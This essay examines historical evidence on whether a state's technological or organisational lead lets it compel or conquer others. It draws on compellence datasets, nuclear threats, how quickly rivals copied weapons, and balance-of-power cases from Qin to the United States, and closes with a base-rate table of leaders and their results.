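Italy had a similar lead in industry over Ethiopia, but on 1 March 1896 it lost the battle of Adwa. About 17,000 troops under Italian command faced roughly 100,000 Ethiopians, many of whom had modern rifles. The Italians advanced at night with poor maps, their columns lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. About 6,000 of the Italian force died. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, though it kept its colony in Eritrea. In 1935 it invaded again, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. Italy had won by any ordinary standard,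 but it held the country for five years before British-led forces and Ethiopian fighters drove it out in 1941.

The Gulf War of 1991 was as one-sided as Omdurman. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's technological lead, but Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that American technology did so well because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. For example, they piled loose sand around their tanks, which didn't stop shells and showed American gunners where to aim. The US Marines also lost very few tanks, though most of theirs were older models. If Biddle is right, the same lead would have produced a much less lopsided result against a competent army.

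The coalition freed Kuwait but did not make Iraq's government obedient. Saddam Hussein crushed uprisings against his rule within weeks and quarrelled with the United States over weapons inspections for years. In 2003, American and British forces took Baghdad in three weeks, then faced an insurgency that lasted far longer than the invasion.

Afghanistan is the clearest case of a stronger side winning quickly and losing later. The United States began bombing on 7 October 2001, relying on airpower, local allies and only a few hundred Americans on the ground. By early December the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had lost every major city. The American force peaked at about 100,000 troops in 2010–11, but the Taliban could shelter in Pakistan and wait, and they retook Kabul on 15 August 2021. A study that ended in 2002 would have counted the war as a victory for the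 stronger side.

A reader's comment on the political science blog Duck of Minerva cites a finding by Patricia Sullivan. Military capability predicts outcomes well when the stronger side can take what it wants by force, but poorly when the weaker side has to change its behaviour voluntarily. This may explain the difference between Kuwait and Afghanistan, since an army can retake a small country by force but can't force a population to accept a government.

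### What happens when strong states make threats

A state that wanted to control the world could hardly occupy all of it, so it would need most governments to obey without a fight. That would require compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent change what it is doing. Deterrence only aims to keep an opponent from starting something. Most scholars think compellence is harder, partly because a government that gives in once may invite further demands.

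*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) provides the main dataset on threats. It contains 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened to use force. It excludes threats between states already at war with each other. Because some threats came from several states at once, the 210 cases include 242 pairs of challenger and target. The target was a minor power in 85% of these pairs.

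Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, use a stricter definition. They count a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force at all, which lowers the rate to a little over 30%. On either definition, the challengers that looked stronger did worse:

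| Challengers compared | Success rate of the apparently stronger group | Success rate of the others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target, against lower | 36% (59 of 163) | 60% (28 of 47) | Sechser |
| Nuclear weapons against a target without them, against all other cases | 18% (6 of 33) | 46% (81 of 177) | Sechser |
| Nuclear-armed, against not nuclear-armed | 20% | 32% | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
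| Nuclear weapons against a target without them, against all other cases | 16% | 33% | Sechser and Fuhrmann |

These are raw rates. After adjusting for the conventional military balance, the stakes, the two states' history of conflict and any shows of force, Sechser and Fuhrmann predicted a 41% chance of success for a challenger without nuclear weapons and 29% for one with them, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that nuclear weapons add no detectable power to compel, but they don't claim that the weapons make threats less effective.

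Researchers offer three reasons why nuclear threats can fail to win concessions. A nuclear bomb can't free a hostage or hold a disputed town, and it may destroy what the threatening state wants. Using one would also lead to sanctions, hostile alliances and more states seeking bombs of their own. Finally, the threatening state can usually live with the situation it is trying to change, so its target doubts that it would accept these consequences.

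Some threats failed even against very weak targets. North Korea refused to release the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran kept its American hostages in 1979, although Sechser and Fuhrmann think that complying would have done little harm to either country's security. The Taliban would not hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001. In Panama in 1989, Manuel Noriega ignored an American demand to give up power, and the United States invaded and removed him. Sechser classifies that as a failed threat, along with the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait. This makes sense for studying threats, but it means that a challenger can get everything it wanted even when its threat is counted as a failure.

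The ten successes that Sechser and Fuhrmann count for nuclear-armed states come from only seven crises. Three countries made the same demand of the Bosnian Serbs in 1994, and the Soviet Union threatened both Britain and France over Suez in 1956. Only two of the seven crises, Suez and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, involved even an implied threat of nuclear attack.

Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, summarises two further tests from Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. In 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, nuclear-armed states won concessions 35% of the time, and other states 36%. The second test covered 19 episodes in which a nuclear-armed state is supposed to have used nuclear threats. Nine failed, including the Soviet ultimatums over Berlin. The other ten are reputed successes, but they found none of them unequivocal. President Truman, for instance, suggested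 in his memoirs that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use the bomb, but he had made no such threat.

### Why would stronger states do worse?

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses reputation to explain why states resist threats from much stronger ones. A government that yields to a much stronger state may expect further demands, because the stronger state can't credibly promise to stop at one. Resisting is harmful, but it may discourage the next threat. A weak challenger poses less of a problem, since it may not be able to press further demands.

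Whether a threat succeeds also depends on how much it demands. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* finds that the United States tried to coerce weak states in 23 cases and failed in about half of them, most often because it demanded something that threatened the target's survival. A state with a large advantage is tempted to demand so much that its opponent has little to lose by fighting.

Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger don't accept that nuclear superiority is useless. They reanalysed Sechser's data in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014), a response to an earlier version of the Sechser and Fuhrmann study. They confirmed that success rates were similar, with nuclear-armed challengers succeeding in 10 of 49 attempts (20%) since 1945 and other challengers in 16 of 69 (23%). This gap is much smaller than the one between 20% and 32%, so most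 of the larger gap comes from before 1945, when nobody had nuclear weapons and Germany and Japan were making demands of much weaker neighbours.

They then divided by opportunities instead of attempts:

| Since 1945 | Nuclear-armed states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at compellence | 1 per 1,000 opportunities | 1 per 16,000 |
| Successes | 1 per 5,000 opportunities | 1 per 69,000 |

By this measure, nuclear-armed states compelled others about 14 times as often as other states did, almost entirely because they tried more often. All 49 of their attempts were against states with fewer warheads or none.

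This is a useful correction, but it may show little about the effect of nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states include the great powers, which have navies, allies and interests on several continents. Most pairs of other states, such as Bolivia and Burma, have neither reason nor means to threaten each other, yet they are still counted as opportunities for a threat. When Sechser and Fuhrmann modelled the decision to make a threat, allowing for other causes of crises, they found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to make one than other states. The absence of threats against states with more warheads is harder to dismiss, although such threats were possible between only a few pairs of states.

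*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013), an earlier study that used a different dataset, links nuclear superiority to victory in crises between nuclear-armed states. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that most of the crises in that dataset involved no threat. For example, the dataset counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union because Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft and Moscow had denounced the operation. Kroenig objected in turn, on Duck of Minerva, that Sechser's dataset was new and that scholars had not yet checked it.

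Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps have mistakenly counted crises in which a state had nuclear weapons, rather than those in which it threatened to use them. They found a nuclear threat in only 6 of the 50 cases with a nuclear-armed challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Of the 19 episodes in the case studies, only about half a dozen remain after excluding those with no nuclear threat and those in which the threat was meant to deter.

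One search found ten nuclear threats meant to compel since 1945, of which three succeeded, or 30%. The successes were the American threat to keep bombing Japan in August 1945, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that brought China back to negotiations over their border. Without Japan, where the bomb's part in the surrender is disputed, the rate would be two in nine, or 22%. The Cuban case is mixed because the United States also agreed to remove missiles from Turkey.

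### How selection can hide an advantage

States choose when to make threats and when to give in, so the recorded threats are not a random sample of disputes. Governments that expect to lose may yield before anyone threatens them, and those cases don't appear in the dataset.

Suppose a strong state and a weaker state each want something from 100 other governments. Sixty governments give way to the strong state as soon as they see a dispute coming. It threatens the other 40, and 8 comply. Only 10 governments give way early to the weaker state. It threatens the other 90, and 29 comply. The recorded success rates, which count only threats, are 20% for the strong state and 32% for the weaker one, the same as in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. But the strong state got its way with 68 governments and the weaker one with 39. I made these numbers up, and they show only that the recorded rates are compatible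 with a large hidden advantage for the strong state.

Selection also affects how much states ask for. Duck of Minerva gives an example in which a strong state could expect to win 80% of a disputed territory in a war and a weak one 20%. The strong state asks for 90% and the weak one for 30%, and each has an even chance that the target will agree in order to avoid the costs of fighting. Their threats succeed equally often, but the strong state ends up with 85% of the territory on average and the weak one with 25%.

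Kyle Beardsley raises a similar objection in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. He adds that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If ambitious states, or states that are bad at getting their way, are more likely to build them, comparing nuclear-armed states with other states will make the weapons look less useful than they are.

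Sechser and Fuhrmann tried several ways of dealing with these problems. They found that 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72% of other states' demands, so higher stakes don't seem to explain why nuclear-armed states' threats fail. This is only a partial answer, since a demand for one village and a demand for half a country both count as territorial. They also examined disputes in which one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through, where any later concession should be visible, and again found no nuclear advantage. They admit that none of their methods removes the problems entirely.

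Downes and Glaser doubt that counts of nuclear threats miss many concessions made before any threat. A government would give up something important in advance only if it expected a nuclear threat, and even then it could usually wait for the threat before conceding. They know of no clear example. A study by Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argues that simply acquiring the bomb can bring concessions. They point out that three of its four cases involve concessions from allies, and that there are other good explanations for the fourth, the American decision to recognise Communist China. Conventional power, by contrast, can bring concessions without a threat. Finland, for instance, avoided offending the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, after fighting it twice and losing territory.

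Selection also affects when superiority should help. A target that knew about the challenger's weapons and still chose to resist has already taken them into account, and it probably cares a great deal about the issue. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) therefore expect an advantage to show mainly when it comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945. Atahualpa was similarly surprised, having never seen cavalry charge. A lead may be most useful before opponents know what it can do, which would make the first use of a new technology more effective than the average use.

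### What the rates imply about control of the world

Success in these studies usually means winning a war or having a demand met, which is often only a limited gain in the terms used earlier. Only 23 of Sechser's 210 threats included a demand to change a government or its leaders. The 41% compliance rate therefore mostly reflects other demands, such as those for a border province or the return of weapons inspectors. Haun's finding suggests that governments would agree to foreign rule much less often, because it threatens their survival more than almost any other demand.

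Threats have sometimes led to control. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three agreed, and it annexed them the next year. It also threatened Finland, which refused its demands and, after a winter of fighting, lost territory but kept its independence. All four countries were small neighbours of a great power with a huge army. Only 20 of the 242 pairs in Sechser's data involve one major power threatening another, and the most famous of these, the Cuban missile crisis, ended in a bargain.

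The selection problem matters less for world control than for the argument about nuclear weapons. Even if most governments quietly give way to a stronger state, a state that wants to control everybody must also overcome the governments that don't. The data cover those governments, and most of them refused the stronger state's demands.

The win rate in wars seems more encouraging for a would-be conqueror, but a 71% chance of winning each of ten wars would give it only about a 3% chance of winning all ten, if the wars were independent. They would not be. A conqueror might gain allies and resources from each victory, as Cortés did, or its victories might frighten the remaining states into combining against it. A lead large enough to win one war easily might also win the next nine. The 3% figure is not a forecast, but it shows that a state can be likely to beat any single opponent and still be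 very unlikely to beat all of them.

None of these studies isolates a large technological lead, and the worst results for strong states involve nuclear weapons, which have unusual limits. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives nuclear superiority only a narrow role in crises, mainly in helping a state with weak conventional forces resist another state's demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the poor record of nuclear threats largely by the indiscriminate destruction nuclear weapons cause. That reasoning would not apply to a weapon that could disarm an opponent or seize territory with little destruction, so the nuclear record is weak evidence of how often such a weapon would succeed, though its holder would still have to govern whatever it seized.

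## Do rivals catch up or combine before a leader can take control?

A state that intends to subdue every other state needs its lead to last until the final war. Rivals can shorten the lead by acquiring the leader's technology (diffusion) or cancel it by arming and allying against the leader (balancing). Cortés avoided both because he won within about two years and the Aztecs' neighbours joined him. Peer rivals start much closer to the leader, so they have less to learn, and they have more strength to combine.

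### How far behind was the second country?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when different countries acquired several strategic technologies. The table takes the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the satellite, the intercontinental missile and the multiple-warhead missile from his list. It adds the stealth fighter and the dreadnought, a type of battleship armed mainly with heavy long-range guns.

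| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, first flight over that range | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
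| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |
| Stealth fighter of the F-22's generation, in service | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | About 12 years |

In every row except the last, the second country needed about five years or less.

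Some of the dates are debatable. The Soviet device of August 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until 1955. But the American device of 1952 weighed more than 70 tonnes, so no aircraft could have dropped it. Which country was first with missiles also depends on the measure. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States had missiles on alert in October 1959, about three months before the Soviet missile formally entered service.

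When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the United States already had a large stockpile, so the test did not make the two countries equal. But a rival that only wants to stay independent can be much weaker than the leader, as long as it can do enough damage to make an attack unattractive.

Most of the rows come from the Cold War, when two very large states were spending heavily on the same weapons. Other countries took longer, with Britain testing a hydrogen bomb in 1957 and China in 1967. The gap to the fastest follower is still the right measure for world control, because the leader would have to defeat that follower too. But these gaps greatly understate how long a leader can stay ahead of one weak opponent, since some states have never acquired any of the seven technologies.

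Bostrom also warns that catching up does not always get easier as the gap grows. He compares a follower to a cyclist who drops so far back that the riders ahead no longer shield him from the wind. Qing China fits the comparison fairly well. It bought modern warships from Europe after the Opium Wars, but lost its fleet and the war to Japan in 1894–95.

### What makes a technology hard to copy?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences by how much money an innovation requires and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. If an innovation requires little of either, everybody adopts it and the inventor gains little. If it is expensive but fits existing organisations, other rich states can follow quickly. His example is nuclear weapons, which an air force that already has bombers can add without reorganising.

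Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy has to reorganise to use them. It has to train pilots, learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea, and give authority to officers who know about flying. Britain built the first true carriers, but its air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the period between the world wars, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to change how it recruits and fights. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while newer ones did.

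Horowitz thinks the hardware itself is seldom the main obstacle. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this was true a century ago but no longer is. They compare Germany's imitation of the British Dreadnought with China's imitation of the American F-22.

Germany had battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought within three to five years of its appearance, despite starting from a weak position. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and it had only slightly more than a decade of experience building battleships when the Dreadnought appeared. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had also obstructed research on turbines, the engines that gave the new ship its speed. The German battleships nevertheless had better armour than Britain's, and at Jutland in 1916 German gunnery was nearly as accurate, with 2.3% of shells hitting compared with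 2.45% for the British.

China had far more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it spent some $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 fighter still entered service in 2017 with older and weaker engines than its designers had intended. China had begun work on it in the late 1990s and needed about 20 years, roughly as long as the Americans had needed for the original, to produce what Gilli and Gilli consider an inferior aircraft.

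Their explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each can interfere with others. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work together is tacit, meaning engineers learned it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Thousands of people each hold a small piece of it, so a spy or a defector can take only a fraction. Even the original maker can lose it. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and six years later the Air Force found that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

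A rival can sometimes buy a capability it lacks. Gilli and Gilli point out that Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

Two cases are also a small basis for a claim about the past 150 years. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley objected that the Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided munitions would be a better modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If he is right, complexity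 may have grown less than these two cases suggest.

The evidence on China ends in early 2019. Since then China has fitted the J-20 with its own engines and has probably built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that entered US Air Force service. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece in The Spectator, claims that China has caught up with the West or even surpassed it. It opens with the air battle of May 2025, in which Pakistani pilots flying Chinese-made fighters shot down Indian aircraft, though neither side flew stealth fighters. Still, a determined rival seems to have lagged by one or two decades on the most complex weapon in the table, which is much longer than the other gaps but not permanent.

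A rival can also deprive the leader of the use of a weapon without copying it. The Soviet Union never matched the American carrier fleet, but built submarines and long-range missiles to sink it. Such countermeasures are enough for a state trying to avoid foreign control, although Gilli and Gilli say that they only cancel an enemy's advantage and don't give a state the power to act far from home.

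### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that a country gains power by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy, rather than by inventing them or dominating the newest industries based on them. These technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and need many other changes before they bring large benefits. Ding thinks that spreading them depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant ones.

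Germany dominated the new chemical industry before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the way American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared it would overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding and Dafoe (2023) calculate in *Engines of power* that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

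Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces, using the example of electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of long-range guns, rather than the electric weapons that writers at the time expected. One magazine predicted in 1911 that invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores. Electric motors also raised factory output, which mattered a great deal once wars depended on mass production.

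All this took decades. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship. The army had trouble keeping skilled men, since an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month and a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Armed forces therefore depended on the civilian industry around them. Britain could recruit from its strong electrical industry. Russia lacked such an industry, although its military had sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised firms. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

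Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists and had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 modern ones before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, its newest class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 during the war. This is suggestive, but Britain never had more than about nine submarines in the Baltic, so the gap between the two countries was probably larger than these totals imply.

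Electrification shows that diffusion can stall when a country buys the equipment, or even invents some of it, but lacks the trained people to use it widely. But Britain's most dangerous rival was Germany, not Russia, and Germany's electrical industry was at least as strong as Britain's. As with steam, a general-purpose technology can widen the gap between industrial leaders and everyone else while doing little to separate the leaders from one another.

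Horowitz expects AI to narrow military gaps because companies will develop most of it and sell it widely. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to preserve those gaps if the countries with the strongest armed forces also have the most AI engineers. Both forecasts rest on analogies. Ding and Dafoe add that AI's full military effect might not arrive until the 2050s if it follows the same timetable as electricity, the only analogy behind that date.

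### How often has one state come to dominate?

Balance-of-power theory, in its strong form, holds that independent states will arm and combine until no one among them can dominate the rest. Most of the evidence for it came from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested it on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, in *The balance of power in world history*, collect the studies in full. The regions they cover, with Europe added for comparison, ended up like this:

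| State system | Did one state dominate? |
|---|---|
| Near East, ninth to seventh centuries BC | Yes: Assyria, until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth and fourth centuries BC | Not at first: the Greeks repelled Persia. Macedon later conquered both |
| India, fifth to third centuries BC | Yes: Magadha, under the Maurya dynasty |
| China, to 221 BC | Yes: Qin |
| Mediterranean, third and second centuries BC | Yes: Rome |
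| Mexico and the Andes before 1519 | Yes: the Aztecs and the Incas, each in its own region |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | Mostly: China was by far the strongest, but never ruled Japan |
| Europe since 1500 | No |

One state came to dominate at some point in nearly all of these regions except Europe. This probably overstates how common domination was, because the regions with famous empires also have the best records. The Maya cities, for example, fought for centuries without any of them uniting the rest. But the cases still show that balancing doesn't reliably prevent domination. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises a review of four books on the subject, and the review likewise concludes that the evidence contradicts the theory's stronger versions.

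Balancing failed most often because each state preferred to let others do the fighting. States also disagreed about who was dangerous. In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was nearer than Rome and seemed the bigger threat. Rome defeated Macedon and controlled Greece by 146 BC. Some governments could see what they needed to copy from a stronger neighbour, but their own nobles blocked the changes. Some conquerors were also good at drawing taxes and soldiers from the people they conquered, so each victory made them stronger.

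All of these were regional systems. Rome at its height ruled perhaps a quarter of the world's people and had no means of reaching Han China. The record therefore supports the third of the four levels of outcome, in which a leader dominates a region, but provides no direct evidence about the fourth.

### Qin, where balancing failed

In the fourth century BC, seven large states were competing for control of China. Qin, in the west, was among the more backward until the minister Shang Yang began reforming it in 356 BC. He registered households, gave land to farmers who would pay taxes and serve in the army, and awarded soldiers rank according to how many enemies they killed. Officials answerable to the ruler increasingly governed in place of hereditary lords. Qin's lead came from this organisation, since its weapons were similar to those of the other states.

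The other states knew about such methods, and Wei had tried some of them before Qin did. In Chu, the reformer Wu Qi attacked the privileges of the nobles, who murdered him in 381 BC as soon as the king who protected him died. Horowitz's account would predict this, because the most important changes were the ones that hurt powerful people.

Qin's rivals formed coalitions against it. Five states attacked Qin in 318 BC and failed. Qi, Han and Wei forced Qin to give back some land in 298–296 BC, and another coalition beat Qin in 247 BC. None of these coalitions lasted, because members quarrelled over territory or left when Qin offered them a separate peace. In 284 BC several states even joined Qin and Yan in attacking Qi, until then the other leading power, and Qi never fully recovered.

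In her chapter on China in the collection by Kaufman and colleagues, Victoria Tin-bor Hui stresses that states seeking domination also have strategies, such as bribing ministers, dividing alliances and attacking one victim at a time while reassuring the next. From the 260s BC, Qin followed a policy of befriending distant states and attacking near ones. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered its six rivals one by one. Qi, the farthest away, stayed neutral until the other five had fallen, then surrendered almost without a fight.

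Qin took 135 years from Shang Yang's first reforms to conquer the other Chinese states, so they had time to catch up or combine against it. The Qin dynasty collapsed within 15 years of its victory. The Han dynasty that followed kept much of the Qin administration and lasted, with one interruption, for about four centuries.

### Napoleon, where balancing worked in the end

Revolutionary France also had an organisational lead. In 1793 it began conscripting men on a scale that no other European government had tried. Napoleon divided his armies into corps that could march separately and fight together, which helped him win his land victories of 1805–07.

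The first five coalitions against France, between 1792 and 1809, failed as the coalitions against Qin had. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795 and stayed out of the fighting for more than ten years, and Russia changed sides in 1807. An observer in 1810 could reasonably have concluded that balancing had failed. In 1812, Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

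Napoleon could not conquer Britain, which was protected by the sea and its navy, or Russia, which was too large to occupy. He lost most of an army of about half a million men in Russia. After its defeat in 1806, Prussia had copied French methods, opening its officer corps to commoners and training reserves. In October 1813 the allies fielded well over 300,000 men at Leipzig against Napoleon's roughly 200,000. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed a treaty promising not to make peace separately, and allied troops took Paris later that month.

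Rivals could balance against the leader because its methods had spread to them. The coalition of 1813 was larger than the earlier ones, but its members had also learned to fight and mobilise more like the French. The Prussian king and his nobles accepted reforms they disliked because, after its defeat in 1806, Prussia would otherwise have remained a French dependency. Chu, by contrast, had lost its chance to catch up with Qin when its nobles killed the reformer Wu Qi.

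### Why did nobody combine against the United States?

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States had no peer rival. In the 2000s it accounted for about 40% of the world's military spending. According to the strong version of balance-of-power theory, the other large states should have allied against it, but for at least two decades they did not.

Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) offers one explanation for why other powers did not combine against the United States. The American lead was so large that no plausible alliance could match it, so trying would have been expensive and useless. The United States is also an ocean away from the other great powers, which are close to one another. A Chinese or Russian military build-up would therefore alarm nearby countries first, and they would turn to the United States for protection.

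Other scholars put more weight on American behaviour. Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats more than against power as such, and the United States was not trying to annex Germany or Japan. Jack Levy and William Thompson, in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), found that over the past five centuries European great powers often combined against the strongest land power but seldom against the strongest sea power, which could do them less harm at home. For example, in April 1949 eleven states founded NATO with the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, to counter the Soviet Union, which had a very large army nearby.

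These explanations lead to different forecasts. If other countries did not try to counter American power because the lead was too large, an even larger lead would face less resistance. But if they held back because the United States left most of them alone, a leader that set out to control the world would lose that protection as soon as others understood its aim. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is weak evidence for the second explanation. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory. But no one formed a military alliance against the United States, and the opposition did not stop the invasion.

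Some states armed on their own instead. China's military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, according to Gilli and Gilli. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and its officials have since cited the fates of Iraq and Libya as reasons for keeping its nuclear weapons.

The United States did not gain control of the world, even though no coalition formed against it. Barry Posen's *Command of the Commons* (2003) describes American command of the open sea, space and the air at high altitude. Enemies could still fight well in cities, in mountains and close to their own shores. Russia and China also kept nuclear weapons that could reach American cities, so the United States could not threaten either with conquest. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 despite American opposition. Cuba's Communist government, 90 miles from Florida,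 survived the 1990s without Soviet support.

American leaders did not try to govern the world, so this lead also ended without an attempt at control. It is still more informative than the nuclear monopoly, because the United States pursued many smaller goals, such as disarming North Korea and keeping Russia out of Ukraine, and failed at several of them even though no alliance blocked it.

### Which process did more?

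Diffusion did more than coalitions to limit leads that rested mainly on technology. Individual rivals ended the American atomic monopoly and Britain's industrial lead by building up the same capability. Britain had tried to protect its lead with export bans, but they failed. After 1991, the strongest limit on American power was nuclear weapons, which had spread decades earlier. A nuclear-armed state does not need allies to make itself too dangerous to conquer, so it does not have to persuade others to share the fighting.

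Coalitions of rivals mattered most against large armies on a shared continent, such as those of Napoleon and of Germany in the two world wars. Even there, they were slow and unreliable. Defeating France took more than 20 years, and the effort might have failed without Russia's size and Britain's money. A forecaster would be unwise to count on a coalition forming in time.

Weak states gained little from catching up or combining before a leader could take control. Most African societies could not build modern rifles in the 1890s, and few could buy enough of them. A few weak states, such as Siam, survived because of rivalry between empires.

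## What base rate do these cases give?

Any base rate for leads depends on which cases are chosen. The table below lists twenty pairs of leader and opponent from the history above. Each leader had a clear advantage over its opponent in technology, organisation or wealth. King Sebastian's invasion of Morocco is not included because he had no such advantage. The last column gives the best result the leader reached and roughly how long it lasted. A question mark means that a reasonable historian might code the entry differently.

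| Leader and opponent | Lead and its rough length | Peer rival? | Sought control? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin over six Chinese states, 356–221 BC | Organisation (?); length unclear | Yes | Yes | Dominance of a region, 15 years |
| Portugal over Indian Ocean states, 1510–15 | Ships and naval guns; probably decades | Yes (?) | No | Limited gain (?), a century or more |
| Spain over the peoples of Florida, 1513–62 | Steel, horses and guns; many centuries | No | Yes | None |
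| Spain over the Aztecs, 1519–21 | The same | No | Yes | Control of one opponent, 300 years |
| Spain over the Incas, 1532–72 | The same | No | Yes | Control of one opponent, about 250 years |
| Spain over the Mapuche, 1550–1641 | The same at first | No | Yes | Limited gain, about 50 years |
| East India Company over Indian states, 1757–1818 | Drill, credit and sea power; small in weapons | No (?) | Yes (?) | Dominance of a region, about 130 years |
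| France over other European powers, 1792–1814 | Organisation (?); 10–20 years | Yes | Yes | Control of one opponent (?), about 6 years |
| Britain over other European powers, 1815–70 | Industry; about 35 years in iron | Yes | No | Limited gain, 14 years |
| Britain over China, 1839–60 | Industry and steamships; many decades | No | No | Limited gain, about a century |
| Italy over Ethiopia, 1895–96 | Industry; decades | No | Yes | None |
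| Britain over the Mahdist state, 1898 | Industry; decades | No | Yes | Control of one opponent, 58 years |
| United States over Central America and the Caribbean, 1898–1934 | Economy and navy; decades | No | Yes (?) | Dominance of a region, about 35 years |
| Italy over Ethiopia, 1935–41 | Aircraft and industry; decades | No | Yes | Control of one opponent, 5 years |
| United States over Japan, 1945 | Atomic bomb and economy; 4 years or more | No (?) | Yes | Control of one opponent (?), 7 years |
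| United States over the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Atomic bomb, 4 years; larger economy | Yes | No | Limited gain (?) |
| American-led coalition over Iraq, 1991 | Precision weapons; 20–30 years | No | No | Limited gain, still in place |
| United States over Russia and China since 1991 | Spending and advanced weapons; about 12 years in stealth fighters | No (?) | No | Limited gain |
| United States over the Taliban, 2001–21 | Airpower; decades | No | Yes | Control of one opponent (?), 20 years |
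| United States and Britain over Iraq, 2003 | Precision weapons; decades | No | Yes | Control of one opponent (?), about a year |

The next table counts how many leaders reached each level or a higher one.

| Level reached | All cases | Peer rivals | Weaker or isolated opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited gain | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 13 of 15 |
| Control of one opponent | 11 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 9 of 15 |
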